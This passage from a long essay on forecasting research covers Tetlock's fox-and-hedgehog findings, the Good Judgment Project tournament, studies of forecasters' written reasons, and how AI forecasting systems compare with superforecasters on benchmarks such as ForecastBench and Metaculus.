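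Gardner and Tetlock wanted to know where the model's accuracy came from. Beating the average forecast of the specialists who supplied its facts would be much harder than beating 80% of them, because an average often beats 80% or more of the people in it. They also wanted a neutral referee who would publish the data and set the scoring rules in advance. Bueno de Mesquita eagerly agreed to take part, although his model needs questions with a range of possible compromises and works less well on yes-or-no questions.

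Few prominent hedgehogs had reason to let researchers score their forecasts. Gardner and Tetlock imagined a researcher inviting a famous columnist to a fair forecasting contest. The columnist would lose his reputation if he did badly, and even if he did quite well, he might do no better than his readers and slightly worse than a formula that predicts more of the same. So the lack of evidence for hedgehogs on conditional questions may partly reflect who agrees to be scored.

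### A crowd of hedgehogs

Averaging, which Gardner and Tetlock proposed as a rival to the model, had already given hedgehogs their best result in Tetlock's book. Collins reports that Tetlock's average of all the hedgehogs' forecasts was about as accurate as the average of all the foxes' forecasts. The hedgehog average beat 95% of individual hedgehogs, while the fox average beat about 70% of individual foxes.

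These percentages compare each group's average forecast only with the forecasts of its own members, so they measure how much the group gains from pooling. The gain grows with disagreement, as it did for the expert who took the midpoint of two theories. On the two-option Brier scale, the score of an average forecast equals the average of the individual scores minus twice the variance of the forecasts (their mean squared distance from their average). The table gives an invented example with five forecasters of each kind, in which the event happens.

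| | Individual forecasts | Average forecast | Mean individual score | Score of the average forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedgehogs | 95%, 90%, 60%, 15%, 10% | 54% | 0.68 | 0.42 |
| Foxes | 70%, 60%, 55%, 45%, 40% | 54% | 0.45 | 0.42 |

The typical hedgehog in the table does much worse than the typical fox, but the two groups' average forecasts are identical. The first two hedgehogs look brilliant on this question, but their theories may badly mislead them on the next, so over many questions the average forecast beats nearly every hedgehog.

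The rival theories that undermined the claim about long trends are therefore an advantage in a crowd. A Marxist's errors and a libertarian's errors tend to point in opposite directions, so they partly cancel out when the forecasts are averaged. Averaging ten Marxists' forecasts would help much less, because their errors would point the same way. The result does not support listening to a single hedgehog. It also requires all the hedgehogs to state probabilities that can be averaged, which does not happen in a television debate between two of them.

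Pooling forecasts can justify more confidence than any member of the group has. Tetlock gave 80,000 Hours the example of advisers who each put the chance of an event at 70%, but for different reasons, one using code-breaking. If two such advisers started from even odds and their evidence is independent, Bayes' rule gives a combined probability of about 84%, but if they had relied on the same report, it would stay at 70%. Tetlock advised moving the average further from 50% the more diverse the viewpoints behind it are. A group of hedgehogs may well have more diverse viewpoints than a group of foxes, because each fox has already mixed several.

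### Foxes and the break-up of Canada

A fox's readiness to consider many possibilities can also make its forecasts worse. Tetlock showed this by giving some of his experts a scenario exercise around the time of a referendum on independence for Quebec, Canada's mainly French-speaking province. When he simply asked whether Canada would break up, the probabilities of the possible answers added up to 1, as they should. He then divided the outcomes into many detailed scenarios, which combined separatist election victories, referendum results, economic downturns and different levels of bitterness. The experts' probabilities for these scenarios added up to 1.58 on average, and the foxes' added up to 2.09.

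The probabilities should still have added up to 1, because the scenarios divide the same set of possible futures. The total goes wrong when people judge each scenario separately. The table shows how this could happen to an invented expert who had given Canada a 20% chance of breaking up.

| Scenario | Share consistent with the first answer | Probability when judged separately |
|---|---|---|
| Breaks up bitterly in a recession | 8% | 20% |
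| Breaks up amicably in a recession | 2% | 10% |
| Breaks up bitterly without a recession | 6% | 15% |
| Breaks up amicably without a recession | 4% | 15% |
| Stays together after the separatists lose an election | 35% | 40% |
| Stays together after the separatists lose a referendum | 30% | 35% |
| Stays together with no referendum | 15% | 20% |
| **Total** | **100%** | **155%** |

The expert had given 20% to all kinds of break-up together, but the four kinds in the last column add up to 60%. None of the numbers looks foolish on its own. A bitter break-up during a recession, for example, is easy to imagine, and 20% seems a modest chance for it. The total for the scenarios in which Canada stays together rose much less, from 80% to 95%. LeCompte reports the same pattern in Tetlock's results. Imagining a scenario made it seem more likely, and more detail strengthened the effect. It was also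 stronger for scenarios of change than for the status quo, for specialists than for non-specialists, and for foxes than for hedgehogs.

The usual remedy is to scale the probabilities down until they add up to 1. In the example, this turns the 60% for a break-up into 39%. That is almost double the original forecast, although the expert has learned nothing new about Canada. Since Canada stayed together, her Brier score would worsen from 0.08 to 0.30.

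When Tetlock pointed out that forecasters' scenario probabilities were inconsistent with their original forecasts, hedgehogs tended to go back to the original forecasts, while foxes moved toward the scenario probabilities. The exercise lowered the foxes' accuracy to about the hedgehogs' level. Collins summed up its effect as confusing the foxes without opening the hedgehogs' minds. LeCompte calls the evidence on accuracy limited, but it supports Cochrane's worry that people who entertain too many perspectives become muddled. Hedgehogs are better at ignoring distractions, which is an advantage when most of the available detail is noise.

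Foxes made the same mistake about the past. When experts imagined how history might have gone differently, the probabilities again added up to well over 100%, and the foxes' totals were the highest. Scenarios about conditions that had actually existed did help, because they partly corrected the experts' memories of their own forecasts. Collins thinks the results should worry people who recommend scenario planning, or "pre-mortems" in which a team imagines that its plan has already failed. Such exercises may still reveal dangers nobody had thought of, but a forecaster who uses them would do well to write down her overall probability first and then divide it among the scenarios, instead of judging each one from scratch.

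## Whether later forecasting tournaments confirm the finding

Tetlock's evidence for the fox came from 284 experts who answered anonymously and had little reason to try hard. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a research agency of the American intelligence services, made a larger test possible in 2011 when it set five university-based teams to compete at forecasting world events. IARPA chose the questions, on subjects such as the price of oil, changes of leader in Russia and Zimbabwe, and the credit rating of Greece. Each team could recruit and organise forecasters as it liked and combine their answers by any method. IARPA compared the teams' Brier scores, on which lower is better.

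The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock, the psychologist Barbara Mellers and their colleagues, won IARPA's forecasting tournament. IARPA had hoped a team would beat the plain average of a crowd's forecasts by 20% in the first year and 50% in the fourth. Tetlock told the Edge seminar that his team passed the fourth-year target in the first year. He partly credited good management, saying that the rival teams had the right expertise but ran their projects less well.

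The victory is only weak evidence about foxes. Tetlock and colleagues estimated that recruiting better forecasters, training them, and having them work together or trade in a prediction market each added roughly 10%, while better statistical methods of combining the forecasts added about 35%. Those methods help most when the crowd is diverse, so they could work just as well on a crowd of hedgehogs. To learn whether foxes forecast better, we have to compare individual forecasters.

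### How the project chose its superforecasters

Each year the project took the most accurate 2% of its forecasters, called them superforecasters and put them in elite teams. In the second year there were five teams of twelve. The project chose them only for their accuracy, so a hedgehog with a good record could get in.

Tetlock and colleagues report that the superforecasters did not decline from one year to the next, and that their calibration and discrimination both improved. Other experts the researchers had asked beforehand disagreed about what would happen. Some expected the superforecasters to fall back toward the average, as people do when their first results owe much to luck, while others thought that clever people with good records would keep doing well.

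The result rules out pure luck, but some luck may still have played a part. The superforecasters had gained able teammates and a flattering title, and either could have raised their scores enough to hide a modest decline. The researchers planned an experiment to see how ordinary forecasters would do if given a similar title.

Differences in skill also lasted among the other forecasters. Mellers and colleagues picked out the 100 most accurate and the 100 least accurate people after the first 25 questions had closed, and the two groups stayed about half a standard deviation apart over the remaining 174. Since some people are consistently better at forecasting than others, it makes sense to ask whether the better forecasters are the foxes.

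### What predicted accuracy

Mellers and colleagues recruited volunteers through professional societies, alumni associations and science blogs. Participants needed a university degree and had to complete about two hours of psychological and political tests. The analysis covers 743 people who took part in both of the first two years and made at least 30 predictions. Together they made more than 150,000 forecasts on 199 questions. The researchers left out the superforecasters, but report that including them did not change the results.

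The table gives the correlation of each measure with the Brier score, adjusted for question difficulty. A negative number means people who scored higher on the measure tended to forecast more accurately.

| Measure | Correlation with Brier score |
|---|---|
| Number of forecasts made per question (updating) | −0.49 |
| Working in a team | −0.30 |
| Time spent on a question before forecasting | −0.30 |
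| Pattern reasoning | −0.23 |
| Political knowledge, two tests | −0.18 and −0.20 |
| Training in probability | −0.17 |
| Actively open-minded thinking | −0.10 |
| Calling oneself a hedgehog | 0.09 |
| Need for closure | 0.03 |

Mellers and colleagues found that only one of their three measures of thinking style, actively open-minded thinking, predicted accuracy to a statistically significant degree, and the effect was small. If scores follow a bell curve, the more open-minded of two randomly chosen forecasters will be the more accurate about 53% of the time, while the one better at pattern reasoning will be the more accurate about 57% of the time. Open-mindedness no longer made a significant difference in a model that also included intelligence, knowledge, training and teamwork, though it kept a slight one in a fuller model.

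The correlation for the hedgehog question is almost the same size, 0.09, and in the direction Tetlock would have predicted. The paper reports it as not significant, but among 743 people, chance alone would produce a correlation that large only once or twice in a hundred tries, which meets the usual 5% standard. The paper gives no test result that would explain the discrepancy. Whether or not it is significant, the correlation accounts for less than 1% of the differences in accuracy.

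The result for need for closure weakens the original finding more, because more than half of the points on Tetlock's own questionnaire come from items about closure, and closure was almost unrelated to accuracy in the tournament. The closure test was noisy, but the standard correction raises the correlation only from 0.03 to about 0.04.

Self-described foxes did not update more often than hedgehogs either. The correlation between answers to the hedgehog question and the number of forecasts per tournament question was −0.02. In the 2005 study, foxes revised their beliefs much further than hedgehogs when events surprised them. The two results may be compatible, since the tournament figure measures how often forecasters revised, not by how much, but the tournament does not support the earlier result.

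Averaging a score over the days a question stays open favours forecasters who keep up with the news. When the researchers scored only first forecasts, frequent updaters no longer had an advantage, but the other associations remained strong.

### Reasons the effect might look small

The question may have been a poor measure. It relied on people's descriptions of themselves, and most answers lay close together, with a standard deviation of 0.54, so it barely separated one forecaster from another. The reported range is also odd. The paper gives a minimum of 1.9 and a maximum of 6, but a single answer on a five-point scale should be a whole number no higher than 5. Perhaps the table reports an average of several answers on some other scale. The weak result for this item is therefore only weak evidence for or against Tetlock.

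The volunteers also scored unusually high on the test of actively open-minded thinking, which runs from 1 to 7. Their average was 5.91, and nobody scored below the midpoint of 4. Firmly closed-minded people either did not sign up or did not describe themselves that way. A trait that varies little among the people in a study can't explain much of the difference in their accuracy. If a broader group varied twice as much in open-mindedness, and the trait helped accuracy to the same degree, its correlation with accuracy would be about 0.20 instead of 0.10, level with that of political knowledge. The pundits Tetlock had in mind in 2005 might well vary that much, but few of them enter tournaments.

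The tournament's questions stayed open for 109 days on average, whereas most of Tetlock's earlier questions were about events one to five years away. His hedgehogs had done worst on long-range questions in their own specialties. The tournament put questions on all subjects to all forecasters, over months, so it hardly tested the conditions under which the gap between foxes and hedgehogs had been widest.

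The tournament may also have made hedgehogs behave more like foxes. Forecasters saw their Brier scores whenever a question closed, and leaderboards displayed the best scores. Tetlock and colleagues note that other researchers found very little overconfidence among the project's forecasters, about as little as among weather forecasters. Overconfidence had greatly worsened the hedgehogs' scores in Tetlock's 2005 book, so if regular scoring removes it, much of the foxes' advantage should disappear too.

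Strong opinions could still hurt forecasts. Tetlock described a question about whether Swiss or French scientists would find polonium, a radioactive poison, in the remains of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat. Some forecasters read it as asking whether Israel had killed him, were sure it had not, and answered no. The best superforecasters thought of several other ways the polonium could have got there. The scientists did find some. A single question proves little, but this one shows how a fixed idea can lead someone to answer a different question from the one asked.

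### Can people learn to think like foxes?

The study's strongest evidence about causes comes from training and teamwork, because the researchers assigned people to them at random. The training took about an hour and taught forecasters to start from how often similar events had happened, to average several estimates, and to watch for wishful thinking and for seeking only evidence that confirms a belief. Tetlock said it improved accuracy by about 10% over the following year. Team members shared articles and argued over one another's reasons, which exposed them to views they might not have thought of.

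Much of this sounds like a fox's way of working. Tetlock said at the seminar that active open-mindedness is "close to this notion of being more foxlike". But Peter Lee, another participant, thought the training looked like an impressive way of creating "forecasting hedgehogs". Tetlock answered that the project encouraged people to avoid tunnel vision and look at each problem from several perspectives.

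Lee had a point, because starting every forecast from the record of similar events is one rule for everything, and someone who follows it must first put aside the particulars of the case. Berlin's Tolstoy, who saw what made each thing different, would have found that hard. The training also included fox-like advice, such as averaging several estimates, and the study can't separate the effects. In the first year, a rival course taught people to imagine more possible futures and use decision trees. The researchers dropped it because the course in probability worked better. This fits Tetlock's earlier finding that imagining many scenarios made foxes less accurate.

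Laboratory work offers one explanation of why open-mindedness might help. In *The role of actively open-minded thinking in information acquisition, accuracy, and calibration*, Haran, Ritov and Mellers (2013) showed 183 people a screen of scattered objects for four seconds at a time, as many times as they liked, then asked them to guess which kind of object was most common. People who scored higher on actively open-minded thinking looked more often and guessed better. Three other traits, including perseverance and enjoyment of hard thinking, did not predict who guessed well. Haran and colleagues concluded that open-minded people did better because they gathered more information.

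The tournament data don't show the same pattern. Open-minded forecasters spent hardly any more time on a question and updated hardly any more often than others (a correlation of 0.05 in both cases). The project's website could not record what people read elsewhere, so open-minded forecasters may still have gathered more information.

### What forecasters wrote

Someone's written reasons for a forecast may reveal more about how they think than a questionnaire does. Zong, Ritter and Hovy (2020), in *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text*, compared the 500 most accurate and 500 least accurate of 2,284 users of Good Judgment Open, a public website where anyone can forecast and explain why. The better forecasters made more statements that a language program classed as uncertain, quoted outside sources more often, wrote with less emotion, and referred more to the past and less to the present and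 future.

Good and poor forecasters also used different phrases. Opening a sentence with "however" was among the strongest signs of a good forecaster, along with "based on" and "it seems unlikely". Signs of a poor one included "there will be" and "he will". This agrees with Gardner and Tetlock's remark that foxes say "however" where hedgehogs say "moreover". Zong and colleagues could identify a person's group from the text alone about 70% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. But most of these users had written reasons for only about nine forecasts, so few that luck must have put some people in the wrong group.

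A much larger study, *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026), by Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, including Tetlock, used 55,463 forecasts with written reasons from all four years of the Good Judgment Project. The researchers listed sixty patterns of reasoning and had GPT-4o, OpenAI's language model, grade each text from 0 to 2 on every pattern. They then built a formula to combine the grades into one score and tested it on forecasts they had not used to build it.

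The score correlated with accuracy at 0.19 for single forecasts and 0.51 for forecasters over a season. The second figure is higher because luck strongly affects a single outcome but evens out over many. No questionnaire used by Mellers and colleagues had come close to 0.51, but the comparison overstates the new method's advantage, since its formula combines dozens of patterns.

Nobody graded the texts as fox or hedgehog. Several of the patterns nevertheless describe a hedgehog's faults, and they went with poor accuracy:

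- Reducing a complicated situation to a simplistic view of it carried the heaviest penalty in the formula for forecasters.
- Extreme confidence carried the heaviest penalty in the formula for single forecasts.
- Citing evidence for one outcome without looking for evidence of others counted against people in both formulas.

The first of these is partly circular. Its definition includes the word "over-simplifying", so the grader has to decide that a simple view is too simple before marking it down. A hedgehog whose one idea fitted the case might not be marked down.

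Other results fit the fox less well. Gardner and Tetlock had described calling an outcome inevitable or impossible as typical of hedgehogs, but texts that did so tended to accompany better forecasts once the formula had allowed for the other patterns. One likely reason is that many tournament questions asked whether something dramatic would happen within a few months, and "impossible" was often nearly right. The pattern for weighing conflicting considerations, with words such as "however" and "but", dropped out of both formulas. Such a formula discards a pattern when others carry the same information, so weighing both sides may still be useful, but it added little beyond avoiding the faults in the list.

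The two studies of text also seem to disagree about doubt. Zong and colleagues linked uncertain statements with skill, while Karvetski and colleagues found that speculation with words like "could" and "might" was weakly linked with lower skill. The difference may lie in the kind of doubt. "It seems unlikely" commits the writer to a probability below 50%, but "might", as Tetlock had complained, can mean almost any probability. If so, a fox's readiness to say "maybe" helps only when it comes with a rough probability.

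The scores were more useful for identifying bad forecasters than the best ones. Accuracy rose steeply with score among the lowest-scoring third of forecasters, but much less above that. So the absence of bad habits seems to distinguish competent forecasters from poor ones, while excellence depends on something else. Past accuracy was still a better guide than the written reasons, with a correlation of 0.70 from one season to the next, against 0.55 for the reasons.

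Human readers did worse than the formula. During the tournament's last year, other forecasters had rated some of the texts for usefulness, and their ratings correlated with the accuracy of single forecasts at 0.07, against 0.23 for the formula on the same texts. The raters liked long explanations, although length had almost nothing to do with accuracy, and they barely marked down extreme confidence. If experienced forecasters don't penalise overconfidence when they read an argument, it is less surprising that television producers don't either. The comparison was not quite equal, because the language model saw the forecaster's probability along with the reasons, while the human readers saw only the reasons.

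A language model's training data might also have included the outcomes of events from 2011 to 2015. To guard against this, Karvetski and colleagues applied the same formula to a separate study whose 24 questions came due in summer 2025, after the model's training data ended. The correlation for forecasters fell only from 0.51 to 0.46. In that study human readers did slightly better than the formula on single forecasts, so they may not always do as poorly as they did in the tournament.

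All of this evidence is correlational, and forecasters may write down reasons they thought of after making their forecasts. But there is some experimental support, since the forecasters whom the project randomly chose to train later used more statistical reasoning and more facts in their written reasons.

### How much of the fox finding survives

Later research supports the direction of Tetlock's finding. Almost every comparison favours the more open-minded or less dogmatic forecaster, and Zong and colleagues reached a similar result without Tetlock's involvement. But the effect is smaller, at least for keen volunteers answering questions a few months ahead. In 2005 a person's place on the scale from hedgehog to fox was the best predictor of accuracy. In the tournament, the closest substitutes for that scale were much weaker predictors than reasoning ability, political knowledge, training,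 teamwork and how much attention forecasters gave the questions.

The tournament did not test whether the 2005 result still holds for specialists who make confident claims about their own field over several years. Testing that would require Tetlock's 13 items, a group that included some real dogmatists, and questions lasting long enough for a theory to go badly wrong. Until someone runs that study, the evidence for the original claim comes mainly from the experts Tetlock first studied.

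Later work shifts the claim from what kind of thinker a forecaster is to how the forecaster reasons. Whether forecasters say they are more like a hedgehog or a fox predicts very little about their accuracy. Their written reasons predict a good deal more, and training can change how they reason. Berlin thought Tolstoy could not stop being a fox however much he wanted to, but forecasters seem able to pick up some of a fox's habits in about an hour, whatever they are by nature.

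## How far ahead any forecaster can see, human or machine

Training, practice and teamwork all improved forecasts in the Good Judgment Project, but nobody came close to a perfect score. The remaining errors could come from ignorance, irreducible uncertainty or both. Ignorance here means lacking a fact, a theory or the time to think, so a better-informed person would have done better. Irreducible uncertainty is the part that no forecaster can remove.

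Irreducible uncertainty limits how low a forecaster's expected Brier score can be. If the best probability anyone could give an event is q, the lowest expected score is 2q(1 − q). For a football match that the stronger team has a 60% chance of winning, that is 0.48, barely below the 0.5 that a person gets by always saying 50%. For an event with a 99% chance, it is about 0.02. A forecaster who averages 0.10 on near-certain events therefore has more room to improve than one who averages 0.48 on such matches, who may already be forecasting as well as anyone could.

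Nobody can look up q, but comparing forecasters helps to show how much of their error comes from ignorance. According to the Hindustan Times, Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters could tell events that would happen from events that would not as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. Much of what ordinary forecasters missed was therefore foreseeable. It is harder to show that an error was unavoidable, because when nobody can improve on a forecast, every forecaster may lack the same fact.

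### The case for a horizon

Gardner and Tetlock argued that some uncertainty will remain however much forecasting methods improve. Their first example was *The Economist*, whose annual forecasts for 2011, published the previous December, gave no hint of the uprisings in the Middle East, the earthquake and tsunami in Japan, or the killing of Osama bin Laden. They considered these the top three events of the first half of that year and knew of nobody who had predicted any of them.

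They compared the problem to forecasting the weather. Weather forecasters are among the best-calibrated professionals, but their accuracy falls after three or four days, and Gardner and Tetlock wrote that beyond a week one might as well flip a coin. According to the Hindustan Times, weather forecasts become random at about 15 days. Accuracy falls because the atmosphere is chaotic, so small errors in measuring today's weather keep growing. If an error doubles every two days, halving today's error extends the useful forecast by two days, and measurements a thousand times as precise extend it by only about twenty. Gardner and Tetlock called this pattern "the diminishing marginal predictive returns of knowledge". Tetlock's research on experts had shown that in politics these returns fall off surprisingly early.

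Gardner and Tetlock also described earthquakes and economies as complex systems, in which opposing forces stay in balance until a tiny shift at the right spot upsets it. Scientists once expected that better geology would let them predict earthquakes. Gardner and Tetlock thought that, unless a discovery overturns current theory, nobody will ever predict the time and place of one, and the most we can hope for is a sense of the odds.

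The uprisings of 2011, set off by a fruit seller's suicidal protest in Tunisia, show the limits of political forecasting. American intelligence analysts had often said that Tunisia and Egypt contained forces capable of causing unrest, but those forces had been there for years, even decades, so they gave little indication of when it would come. Even after the protests began, their course depended on what millions of people expected of one another. A protester in Cairo would be safe if everyone else went but might be tortured if others stayed at home. A huge crowd might bring down the government or frighten it into ordering soldiers to fire, and whether the soldiers obeyed would depend partly on who they thought was winning. Unlike clouds, people react to one another's predictions, which adds a kind of uncertainty that the weather lacks.

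The example supports a narrower claim than it seems to. Nobody could have named the fruit seller or the month, but an analyst could have listed the fragile regimes and given each a 5% chance of falling in any one year. If one in twenty then fell each year, the forecasts would have been well calibrated and would have distinguished fragile countries such as Egypt from stable ones such as Denmark. Bin Laden's death is a poor example of irreducible uncertainty, because a few American officials were already watching his house when *The Economist* made its forecasts. Everybody else was surprised because the operation was kept secret from them.

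How far ahead forecasters can see also depends on the subject. In the 25-year test by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, specialists beat generalists at forecasting the spread of nuclear weapons but not changes in national borders. Scott Alexander, of the blog Astral Codex Ten, calls a study of 25-year forecasts the "lone bright spot" in research on the distant future, because scientists rarely want to wait decades for a result.

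### Machines reach the best human forecasters

A forecaster who could read far more than any person would help to show how much forecasting error comes from ignorance. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, can now read that much. An AI forecaster usually combines one or more of these models with a program that has them research a question before answering. The system from Cassi AI, a forecasting startup, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, collects forecasts from several models and has another model examine their reasoning and choose a final number.

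Its method is close to a fox's because it mixes many partial views. The forecasting website Metaculus also gives its own bots standard instructions to state the outcome if nothing changes, then describe a scenario leading to each answer. The instructions include the reminder that "the world changes slowly most of the time".

Some earlier claims that machines had matched the best humans came from tests on events that had already happened. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of Metaculus's research, casts doubt on these claims because a model may have learned the outcomes in training or found them in its searches. Telling models to pretend they do not know the outcomes does not solve this. In one experiment the review cites, the scores of models told to pretend differed by 52% from those of models that really did not know. Testing models on questions about the future avoids the problem.

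ForecastBench is a test of this kind, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock heads. Half of its questions come from databases of prices, conflicts and similar figures, and half from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and similar websites. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the accuracy of several systems was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters'. The best system was Cassi's, and others came from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's was also the first named system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions.

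ForecastBench publishes its results as a Brier Index on which, as Epoch AI explains, 100% is perfect and 50% is an uninformed guess. In a September 2026 column, the economist Tim Harford gave the overall scores:

| Forecaster | Brier Index |
|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 68.9 |
| Best specialised AI | 68.8 |
| Ordinary members of the public | 62.8 |
| Language models without special preparation | just over 61 |

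Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated from the benchmark's public files that, on market questions alone, the superforecasters' index was 75.6 and Cassi's was 76.6 on 11 August. These figures can be compared only with others from the same day, because the index depends on how hard the whole pool of questions is. The superforecasters' index on market questions was 80.3 in April and fell even though their forecasts had not changed.

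The humans in this comparison made their forecasts in July 2024. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that these forecasters had worked largely alone and hardly updated, whereas superforecasters normally discuss and revise their forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute had itself listed the age of the human forecasts as a caveat and planned a new round for autumn 2026.

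Good Judgment also suspected that some systems were copying market prices. The forecasts of GPT-4.5, an older model, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. Dominus tested this by checking whether each entry had beaten the market price in its instructions. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than if they had repeated the price, and none did demonstrably better after a correction for running so many tests. Cassi and the superforecasters came closest to beating it. The superforecasters had also seen the prices, and their Brier score, where lower is better, was about a sixth lower than the market's on the 57 market questions settled so far. The benchmark's own basic models scored 51.5 without the price, which is close to guessing, and 68.1 with it. Repeating the price would have scored about 70.9.

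Metaculus runs a more direct contest. Each season a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots answer the same questions, and the bots can't see the professionals' answers. In the table, a score of 0 means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the humans won.

| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
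| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the last figure and says that neither the humans' lead nor the small change since spring is statistically significant. Four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot in the summer, compared with nine in the spring.

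Bots have done even better in the Metaculus Cup, an open competition held each season. In July 2026, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, forecasters on the site gave a bot a 15% chance of winning the summer Cup. On 5 September a bot won it for the first time, and others came second and fifth. The winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, estimated that he had spent less than 150 hours on the bot.

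The Cup is weaker evidence than the team contest. It has only about fifty questions, its entrants are not necessarily the world's best forecasters, and luck plays a large part. Only two of the ten best humans in the spring were in the top ten partway through the summer. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, compared such tournaments to exhibition matches. A year earlier, though, he had thought that machines could not compete with the best humans on social and political questions.

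### Is human accuracy the ceiling?

Machines might stop near the level of the best human forecasters, or they might pass it and keep going. Daniel Reeves, who co-wrote a 2010 study of prediction markets, expects them to be only slightly better than the best humans over the next couple of years. In July 2026, in AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting*, he argued that most things people want to predict are about as hard as next month's weather. His study found that prediction markets were only slightly better than polls and very simple statistical models at predicting American football, baseball and film revenues. He wrote that a match between two top teams is roughly a coin flip, and that little is left to learn after noting which team is ranked higher. He conceded in a footnote that his argument may not hold for an actual superintelligence.

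Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* that he was "about 70-30" in favour of large further gains. He objected first that Reeves's percentages make the markets' advantage sound too small. The markets beat the models by 3% for sport and 6% for films, measured by root mean squared error, the square root of the average squared gap between forecast and outcome. On the same measure, a model that used both teams' records beat one that used only which team was at home by 0.8 percentage points, and the market beat the better model by a further 0.4. The market's advantage was thus half the improvement from using the teams' records.

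The arithmetic supports him. If the best possible forecast for every match is 60%, even a forecaster who knows everything knowable has a root mean squared error only 2% smaller than someone who says 50% each time. A small percentage can therefore be most of the improvement available. Reeves may still be right that there is little left to find in sport, but his percentages can't be transferred to other subjects.

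Alexander's more important argument is that sport is designed to be unpredictable. Leagues cap salaries and share out new players to keep teams evenly matched, because people don't want to watch a contest whose result is obvious, whereas politics has no such rules. In the sports data, skilled forecasters beat a constant guess of 50% by 0.04 Brier points, while Metaculus's professionals, who answer mostly geopolitical questions, beat it by 0.13.

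The threefold difference shows that world events are more predictable than matches, but it is weaker evidence of how much forecasters can still improve. Anyone can beat 50% by predicting that the United States won't bomb Canada next month. Some of the 0.13 comes from easy questions like that, as Alexander acknowledged, and the simple extrapolations in Tetlock's study would get that part without any insight. To estimate how much better than the best humans a forecaster could be, we would need to know how uncertain the hard questions are, and neither writer measured this.

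Alexander tried to estimate the room anyway, on a scale where the average human scores 0, professional superforecasters 35, the best team of forecasters 40 to 50, and a perfect forecaster 100. He said that all the scores were approximate and that some came from "napkin-math". He then imagined machines improving on the best humans by as much as some earlier advance had improved on what came before it:

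- If the step were as large as the one from simple models to markets in Reeves's study, machines would top out at 56.
- If it were as large as the step from ordinary superforecasters to Samotsvety, a leading forecasting team, they would reach 65.

The 3%, the 6% and the gaps in Brier points are measurements, but the 56 and the 65 depend on the rough scale. The 65 also depends on Samotsvety's own account of its record, which Alexander called generous. It comes from adding the 15-point gap between 35 and 50 to the team's 50. If the team's true score is 40, the gap is only 5 points and the same calculation gives 45. The 70% is a personal judgement, which nobody can score until the machines either stop improving or continue. Even so, Alexander thinks gains of perhaps four to twelve percentage points on prediction markets could be very valuable.

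He also suggested that some large questions might have almost no irreducible uncertainty. He wrote that someone who fully understood AI and economics could know nearly everything there is to know about whether AI will take most human jobs by 2050. That seems doubtful, because the answer depends partly on laws, strikes and elections, in which people will respond to forecasts about AI. The Cairo protesters' problem therefore applies too.

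The 2026 results fit either view. The bot team closed almost the whole gap in one year and then barely moved between spring and summer, but one season is too short to call this a plateau. De Neufville thinks machines have not reached their ceiling, because some of their faults, such as failing to read certain web pages, look easy to fix. If the models keep improving at mathematics and programming for several years while their forecasts stay level with the professionals', Reeves will have better evidence. It still wouldn't be conclusive, because machines and people read the same news and would miss the same unreported facts.

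Forecasts of AI progress show how hard it is to tell ignorance from chance. Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten that leading human and machine forecasters have underestimated its speed every year. He lists among their failures the 5% chance they gave in summer 2026 that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous unsolved problems in mathematics, that year. Errors that always run in the same direction suggest ignorance, and the cause may be the usual method of starting from past rates of change and adjusting them slightly. A hedgehog whose one big idea was that adding computing power reliably brings new abilities may have done better on this subject. Some experts reply that all AI abilities rise and fall together, so the misses amount to one piece of bad luck counted many times.

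### From predicting to steering

Someone who wants to change events needs a different kind of forecast. A person can correctly forecast that a government will fall without knowing how to save it. De Neufville complains that decision makers seldom know what to do with the probability of a single outcome. They also need to know why the outcome is likely and what would make it more or less so. John Cochrane based his defence of hedgehogs on this difference between unconditional and conditional forecasts.

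Even a conditional forecast can mislead. Alexander gives an invented example about an election in 2026 and the American economy in 2027. Suppose the chance of a bad economy now is 50%, the Democrats are more likely to win if voters are angry about it, and the winner makes no difference to what happens next.

| | Economy already bad | Economy good |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of this starting point | 50% | 50% |
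| Chance that the Democrats win | 80% | 40% |
| Chance of a bad economy in 2027, whoever wins | 70% | 20% |

The Democrats win 60% of the time overall. The chance of a bad economy in 2027, if they win, is

(0.5 × 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.2) ÷ 0.6 = 0.53.

If the Republicans win, the same calculation gives 0.33. Both conditional forecasts are correct, and a forecaster who made them would score well. But the bad economy caused the Democrats' victory, so a voter who concluded that Democrats damage the economy would be wrong. A causal forecast has to compare the two winners from the same starting point, and then there is no difference between them in either column of the table.

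Real elections have many such starting conditions. Ten yes-or-no conditions make 1,024 combinations, which a machine could forecast one by one but a panel of people could not. Alexander reports that at least one company tries something like this, though nobody has studied how well it works. The method corrects only for the conditions that someone thinks to include. The probabilities of all the combinations must also add up to 1, and those of Tetlock's foxes did not when they judged the future of Canada, even with far fewer scenarios.

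Astral Codex Ten reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems around November 2025 and found them significantly less accurate on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, apparently because they did not fully understand what a condition was. Experts at the institute expected gradual improvement. In late 2026 they still thought AI systems were worse than top superforecasters, and they declined to guess whether the systems were better than an average clever person. The report is based on conversations, and the institute was preparing a proper benchmark.

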